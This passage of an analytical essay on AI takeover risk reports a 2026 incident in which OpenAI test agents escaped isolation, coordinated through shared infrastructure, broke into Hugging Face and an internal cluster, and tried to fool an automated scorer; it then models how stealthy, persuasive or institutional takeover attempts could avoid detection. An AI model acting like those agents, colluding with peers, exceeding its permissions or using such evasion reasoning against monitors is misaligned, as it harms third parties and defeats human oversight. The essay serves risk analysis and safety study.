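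Results on separate hacking exercises have changed faster than METR's slope suggests. According to UK AISI, no model could complete its expert-level exercises before April 2025, and Mythos Preview now succeeds 73% of the time. With the slope for Opus 4.5 and a doubling time of seven months, even a rise from 10% to 73% would have taken between four and five years. Either hacking ability doubled much faster than every seven months, or the curve for a set of similar exercises is much steeper than the curve for METR's mixed tasks, but these results don't show which.

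Quinn reports in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* that the institute could not determine whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, with its usual safeguards switched off. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat.

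Some of the agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a system that OpenAI used to distribute software. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened next. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. In under 13 hours, agents went from running code on one of the company's machines to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

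The agents already had a way to work out the answers to their exercises. But they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer, so they wanted to find out how it worked and how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the whole effort did not improve the agents' scores.

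### Whether the agents were seeking power

The agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in the published evidence suggests that they aimed to end human control, so this was not a takeover attempt. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The agents did collect power along the way. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack. It classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 66 as wanting shared infrastructure or login details more generally, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. An agent could have several reasons, and the researchers did not have time to check the classifications in detail. OpenAI also found that some agents stopped working on their own exercises and gathered access and information for the group.

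The attack grew much like the allegiance cascades seen in coups and riots. The main message board began with one agent asking for help on 8 July, and by the afternoon of 11 July almost every agent using it was involved in the attack. When the attack began, 533 agents were already active there, and more than 90% of them quickly joined. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its instructions but carried on after noting that its peers were taking part. Another hesitated until a different agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. A few refused to take part, and one agent's objection stopped a plan to email a real researcher.

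About 95% of the agents involved were copies of the same research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Their readiness to join is therefore weak evidence about how a more varied group would behave. But the case does show that agents can combine their power even when operators have designed the test environment to keep them apart.

Some agents also behaved the way the formula for the attempt threshold p* predicts a system with little to lose would. Agents that had spoiled their chance of passing sometimes volunteered for experiments that could end their runs but would give the others useful information. One reasoned that its prospects were probably near zero already, so the sacrifice was rational. Developers who want agents to avoid desperate measures might therefore reward them for stopping when a task is impossible, and OpenAI is now training its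 models to stop in such cases.

### What stopped the attack

OpenAI had several earlier chances to intervene. Agents began exchanging messages through the software system in May, and later that month one of the company's teams noticed some of this activity and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym test but advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, engineers took the system offline. They later rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, but the agents had a new message board within days.

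The attack on Hugging Face slowed on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended at about the same time, including those of all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. The researchers don't know why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, the day after an alert about unusual activity in its own systems. By then, agents had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

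OpenAI has monitors that read an agent's written reasoning and flag dangerous plans, but it had not switched them on for these tests. It estimates that the monitors' current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents wrote openly about what they were doing, which makes this kind of monitoring easier, but none of them alerted a human. They often tried to get past automated checks, but Wijk and colleagues found little sign that they tried to hide from people.

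The case is hard to place on the IST severity scale described earlier. The agents caused real harm and worked against automated safety measures, which are signs of level 4. But people could still shut them down and repair the damage, which fits level 3.

Other companies have had similar problems. At the end of July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, Anadolu Agency reported. The earliest case was in April. The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that Anthropic's agents also escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

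### Early failures on a slope, or a different kind of event

Someone who expects the odds of takeover to rise gradually could see these incidents as the first failures along the way. The agents' actions became more serious in stages over about two months, from leaving notes to reaching the internet, taking over an internal system and attacking another company. OpenAI also found that, as it trained the research model, agents more often tried to probe their surroundings beyond what their tasks allowed. People had time to notice each stage, though they mostly failed to act.

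But none of these incidents is a data point on the success curve for takeover, because no agent tried to take over. The agents did succeed in breaking into Hugging Face, and failed only to find a use for what they took. Someone who expects a sharp threshold for takeover would also expect systems far below it to be able to break into a company. The incidents are about equally likely whether the odds of takeover rise smoothly or sharply, so they give almost no reason to prefer either view.

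The behavior of these agents is more informative about whether AI systems would act before they were likely to succeed. The agents took large risks because of a mistaken belief about the scorer, gained nothing and left a detailed record of their reasoning. This is evidence against the view that every capable system will judge its chances well and wait. It supports titotal's prediction that some AI systems will act too early, at least when they want something much smaller than control of the world.

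The evidence is weaker for systems that do want control. An agent planning a takeover has far more reason to hide from people for months than one trying to pass a test. Investigators also learn mostly about the agents that didn't hide. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the agents would be willing to do more serious harm in other circumstances, because that was outside the agreed scope of their investigation.

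The agents' behaviour also depended on the test conditions. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to break into systems during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and software used in its public products. But a lower rate of misbehaviour per agent may not protect a company that runs tens of thousands of agents at once. If one agent's message can draw in hundreds of others, the risk depends on whether any agent starts, as well as on how many would misbehave on their own.

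### How developers responded

OpenAI shut down the research model and temporarily paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release. In late August it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It now requires monitoring of the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in this training or in tests. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Such a rule could have made a large difference in July, when the agents took hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI took more than a week to realise that the agents were responsible.

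This is some evidence that a limited incident can lead a developer to slow down. However, OpenAI acted only after its agents had attacked another company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The staff who responded on 5 July fixed the problem as a security fault and did not learn that the agents had been working together.

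METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, including what motivated the agents and how training produced those motives. The investigation at OpenAI partly did this, but the company chose the period it covered and could remove confidential information from the published version. A commenter under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called for investigators with the same access and independence as those who examine plane crashes. If companies won't agree to that, the commenter wants the law to require it for incidents above a set severity.

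## Takeover by stealth, persuasion or institutional position

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and for more than a week OpenAI did not know that they were responsible. A contest success function assumes that both sides know they are fighting and that a single number describes each side's power. Either assumption could fail in a takeover, and the power ratio r would then be a poor guide to the odds or have no clear meaning.

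### Power with several dimensions

If power can be measured on a single scale, odds multiply along a chain of opponents. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time, which is odds of 3:1, and B beats C 75% of the time. Under both the ratio form, whatever m is, and the difference form, A must then beat C with odds of 9:1, or 90% of the time, so C cannot be the favourite against A.

Real contests can break this rule. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, beats human professionals, who beat amateurs. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs that were trained specifically to beat KataGo and do so, although most amateurs can beat them. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences, including repeated training against new attackers. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers.

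A weak AI system might similarly find a flaw in the defences of much stronger humans, or humans might find one in a superintelligence. But the Go attackers practised against the program they were going to face. Humans with a copy of an AI system could do the same, whereas an AI system couldn't practise against the world's governments.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists eleven factors that affect whether an AI system's bid for power succeeds, including secrecy, computing resources, money, human labour and control of automated factories. How to combine them depends on the plan. Suppose an AI side has ten times the humans' hacking ability but a tenth of their industrial capacity. If its plan needs only hacking, r is 10. If the plan needs both and the scarcer one sets the limit, r is 0.1. If strength in one can offset weakness in the other, r might be about 1.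 With m at 3, the same system's chance of winning is 99.9%, 0.1% or about 50%, respectively.

### Defining power by who wins

A single scale of power could be inferred from results, as chess ratings are. Chess ratings are informative because ratings from past games predict future ones, but there are no past AI takeovers to learn from. Without that record, "power" would just mean whatever wins, and it would be true by definition that the more powerful side usually wins. For example, if r is defined as the odds of a successful takeover, the ratio form with m = 1 fits every possible takeover perfectly but predicts nothing.

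The steepness of the curve also depends on how power is measured. Suppose the odds of takeover are proportional to the AI side's computing power, so m is 1. If a forecaster measures power by the cube root of computing power, m becomes 3, although nothing about the fight has changed. A claim that the curve is gradual or steep therefore needs a measure that people can read before the fight, such as computing power, money or months of progress. A perfectly sharp threshold is an exception, because it stays sharp under any continuous change of scale.

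### Attempts that nobody notices

A hidden takeover attempt meets only routine monitoring until someone discovers it. Suppose it takes n steps, such as copying the system's weights to an outside server, renting computers under a false name and getting into the controls of a power grid. People detect each step with probability d, independently of the others, and detection ends the attempt. The chance of success is then

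(1 − d)^n ≈ e^(−nd)

where the approximation works well if d is small. With 20 steps and a 5% chance of detection at each, the attempt succeeds 36% of the time. Doubling either the number of steps or the chance of detection cuts this to 12% or 13%.

This formula doesn't include humans' overall strength, so larger human armies wouldn't change the odds. With m at 3, an AI side with a tenth of the humans' power would win an open fight about 0.1% of the time. If it could hide this well, it would take over 36% of the time.

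Let s be the system's skill at hiding divided by the monitors' skill at finding it, and suppose the odds that a step goes unnoticed are s to 1. The chance of success over n steps is then (s/(1 + s))^n, the same formula as for an attacker that must win on every front. With 20 steps, it reaches 10% when s is about 8, 50% when s is 28 and 90% when s is 189. The transition width is 23, compared with 81 for a single open fight with m = 1, so the curve is steeper but still far from a threshold.

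Even so, people might recognise few failures as takeover attempts, because the early steps can look harmless. Suppose staff would mistake any of the first ten steps for a software fault, and only the last ten reveal what the system is doing.

| Chance of detection per step (d) | Takeover succeeds | Caught early and mistaken for a fault | Caught late and recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 89% | 10% |
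| 10% | 12% | 65% | 23% |
| 5% | 36% | 40% | 24% |
| 2.5% | 60% | 22% | 17% |
| 1.25% | 78% | 12% | 10% |

The chance of success rises gradually down the table, but the chance of a recognisable failure is at most 25% for any value of d. People would see an open attempt with a 12% chance of success fail 88% of the time, but they would recognise the failure of a stealthy one with the same chance only 23% of the time. The assumption that staff misread early signs is realistic, since OpenAI's engineers treated their agents' activity on 5 July as an ordinary security fault.

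Carlsmith gives reasons to expect d to fall as AI systems improve. If developers penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect. More capable systems are also better at predicting what people will notice. Warning shots could therefore become rarer even if the systems' motives stayed the same.

The model understates the system's chance of success in at least two ways. If a single blind spot in the monitoring hides either every step or none, a 5% chance of detection gives the system a 95% chance of success however many steps it needs. The system might also be strong enough to fight on after people discover it. If it wins that fight 20% of the time, its overall chance in the 20-step example rises from 36% to 49%.

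### Winning people over

As in a coup, everyone who changes sides strengthens one side and weakens the other. An AI side with 10 units against 100 would draw level if 45 of the 100 switched to its side.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

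| Human persuaders | Increase in agreement, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The increases are relative to a chat about a neutral topic. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders. The odds of converting an opponent were about 1.8 to 2.9 times as high for AI. But each conversation involved only one persuader, so the experiments don't show who would win if an AI and a human argued against each other in front of the same person.

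In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they provide. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The AI systems lost their lead over the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues limited them to human speed and length. The total number of factual claims in a conversation also predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Operators who had to talk to an AI system they distrusted could therefore make it less persuasive by slowing it down and shortening its messages. These limits would help less against a system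 that could talk to millions of people at once.

In a follow-up survey, typically ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A single conversation is therefore unlikely to win lasting support for an AI system, but a system trying to get a password from an official has to persuade them only once.

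The people in these experiments were paid volunteers discussing ordinary policies with strangers, and nobody asked them to betray an employer or give up control of anything important. The results are good evidence that AI systems can be more persuasive than skilled humans in text conversations, but we can't use them to estimate how often an AI system would gain power by persuading people.

### Power that AI systems already hold

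People could also lose control without any attack. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. States that get most of their revenue from oil depend less on their citizens and can be less responsive to them. If AI systems did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, other governments might become less responsive too. AI systems might also replace soldiers and police who could refuse an order.

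Competition would push companies and states to hand over more decisions to AI systems. Attempts to protect people in one area could weaken them in another. For example, if a government supported everyone who had lost a job to AI, those people would become more dependent on the government even as it needed them less. None of this requires an AI system that seeks power. Two sides may never start to fight, in which case there would be no efforts to put into a contest success function.

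*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. If mass unemployment or unrest slowed AI development, the loss of influence might stop. But people would have to notice the loss in time, and Kulveit and colleagues think it would be hard to measure. They suggest tracking AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

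If a fight did follow, the positions that AI systems already held would affect the odds. In the earlier example, where humans have a head start of 100 units, an AI side that commits 50 units against the humans' 100 wins 20% of the time. If half of the head start passes to AI systems as they take over administration, the AI side's chance rises to 40%, even though neither side commits more units. If all of it passes, the chance is 60%.

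Humans might also put AI systems in such positions while trying to seize power themselves. A small group could stage a coup by using AI systems to replace soldiers and officials who would have refused to take part. The plotters would then have few people to keep the AI systems in check, and a disloyal system might be able to take control from them easily. The systems' power would count towards the plotters' side during the coup, but possibly towards an AI side afterwards. The power ratio between AI and humans could therefore change enormously without any fight between them.

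### Outcomes between victory and defeat

A contest success function with only two outcomes leaves out cases where people lose some control but not all of it. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may still be wealthy but have less and less say, from absolute disempowerment, in which they may struggle to meet basic needs.

Carlsmith considers a standoff in which an AI system has made so many backup copies that humans could destroy them all only by taking an extreme step, such as shutting down the internet. Humans might then share power with it. He doubts that this would be stable, because a system with long-term goals would have reasons and opportunities to gain more power.

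Suppose that in each year of such a standoff there is a probability g that the AI side takes over completely and a probability h that humans regain full control. The chance that the standoff eventually ends in takeover is

g / (g + h)

If g is 3% and h is 1%, this is 75%. An attempt with a 10% chance of immediate success and a 30% chance of a standoff would then eventually lead to takeover 32.5% of the time. Counting standoffs as failures would put the risk at 10%.

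### What a single scale can still do

An analyst can keep a single measure of power by defining it in terms of the odds of success. That measure can't then be used to predict how quickly the odds rise when an AI side's computing power or skill doubles. But many of the earlier results, including the attempt threshold and the range of deals that both sides would prefer to war, depend only on the probability of success, p, so they apply whether p comes from fighting, hiding or persuading.

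Evidence from games suggests that a single scale of strength works better when the sides are far apart. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) found in nine games that strategies can be arranged by overall strength, with cycles among strategies of similar strength. The number of cycles varies with the level of play, like the width of a spinning top. *JiangJun* (2023) found that cycles in more than 10,000 games of Chinese chess were most common at middle ratings and rarer towards the top and bottom.

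How steeply the odds of winning rise with relative strength, and whether they jump at a threshold, matters most when the sides are fairly close in strength. In that range, cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A can make a single ranking of strength unreliable. The Go attackers also show that an opponent trained to beat a particular player can overcome a large gap in general skill.

A scale can also rank the sides correctly but get the odds wrong. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) shows this with simulated players of rock-paper-scissors. When the players choose only between rock and scissors, their chances of winning don't quite fit a single scale, but the scale still identifies the likely winner of each match. When each player favours a different one of the three moves, no ranking can identify the likely winner of every match.

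One repair is to give each player two scores, u and v, as *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) describes. The gap C1 − C2 in the difference form then becomes

u1 × v2 − u2 × v1

If everyone's v is 1, this is the ordinary difference form. With other scores, A can beat B while B beats C and C beats A. But one pair of scores per player can describe only a complete ranking or a cycle that includes everyone, so a mixture of the two requires more scores per player. Nobody could estimate these scores without a record of takeovers.

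Modeling each route to takeover separately is more practical, using the detection formula for hidden attempts, headstarts for institutional positions and draws for standoffs. An AI side can choose its route, so if it judges the odds well, its chance of success is at least as high as on its best route. Suppose it has a 36% chance of success by hiding, 20% by persuasion and 0.1% in an open fight. If better monitoring cuts the chance by hiding to 12%, the AI side can switch to persuasion, so its best chance falls only to 20%.
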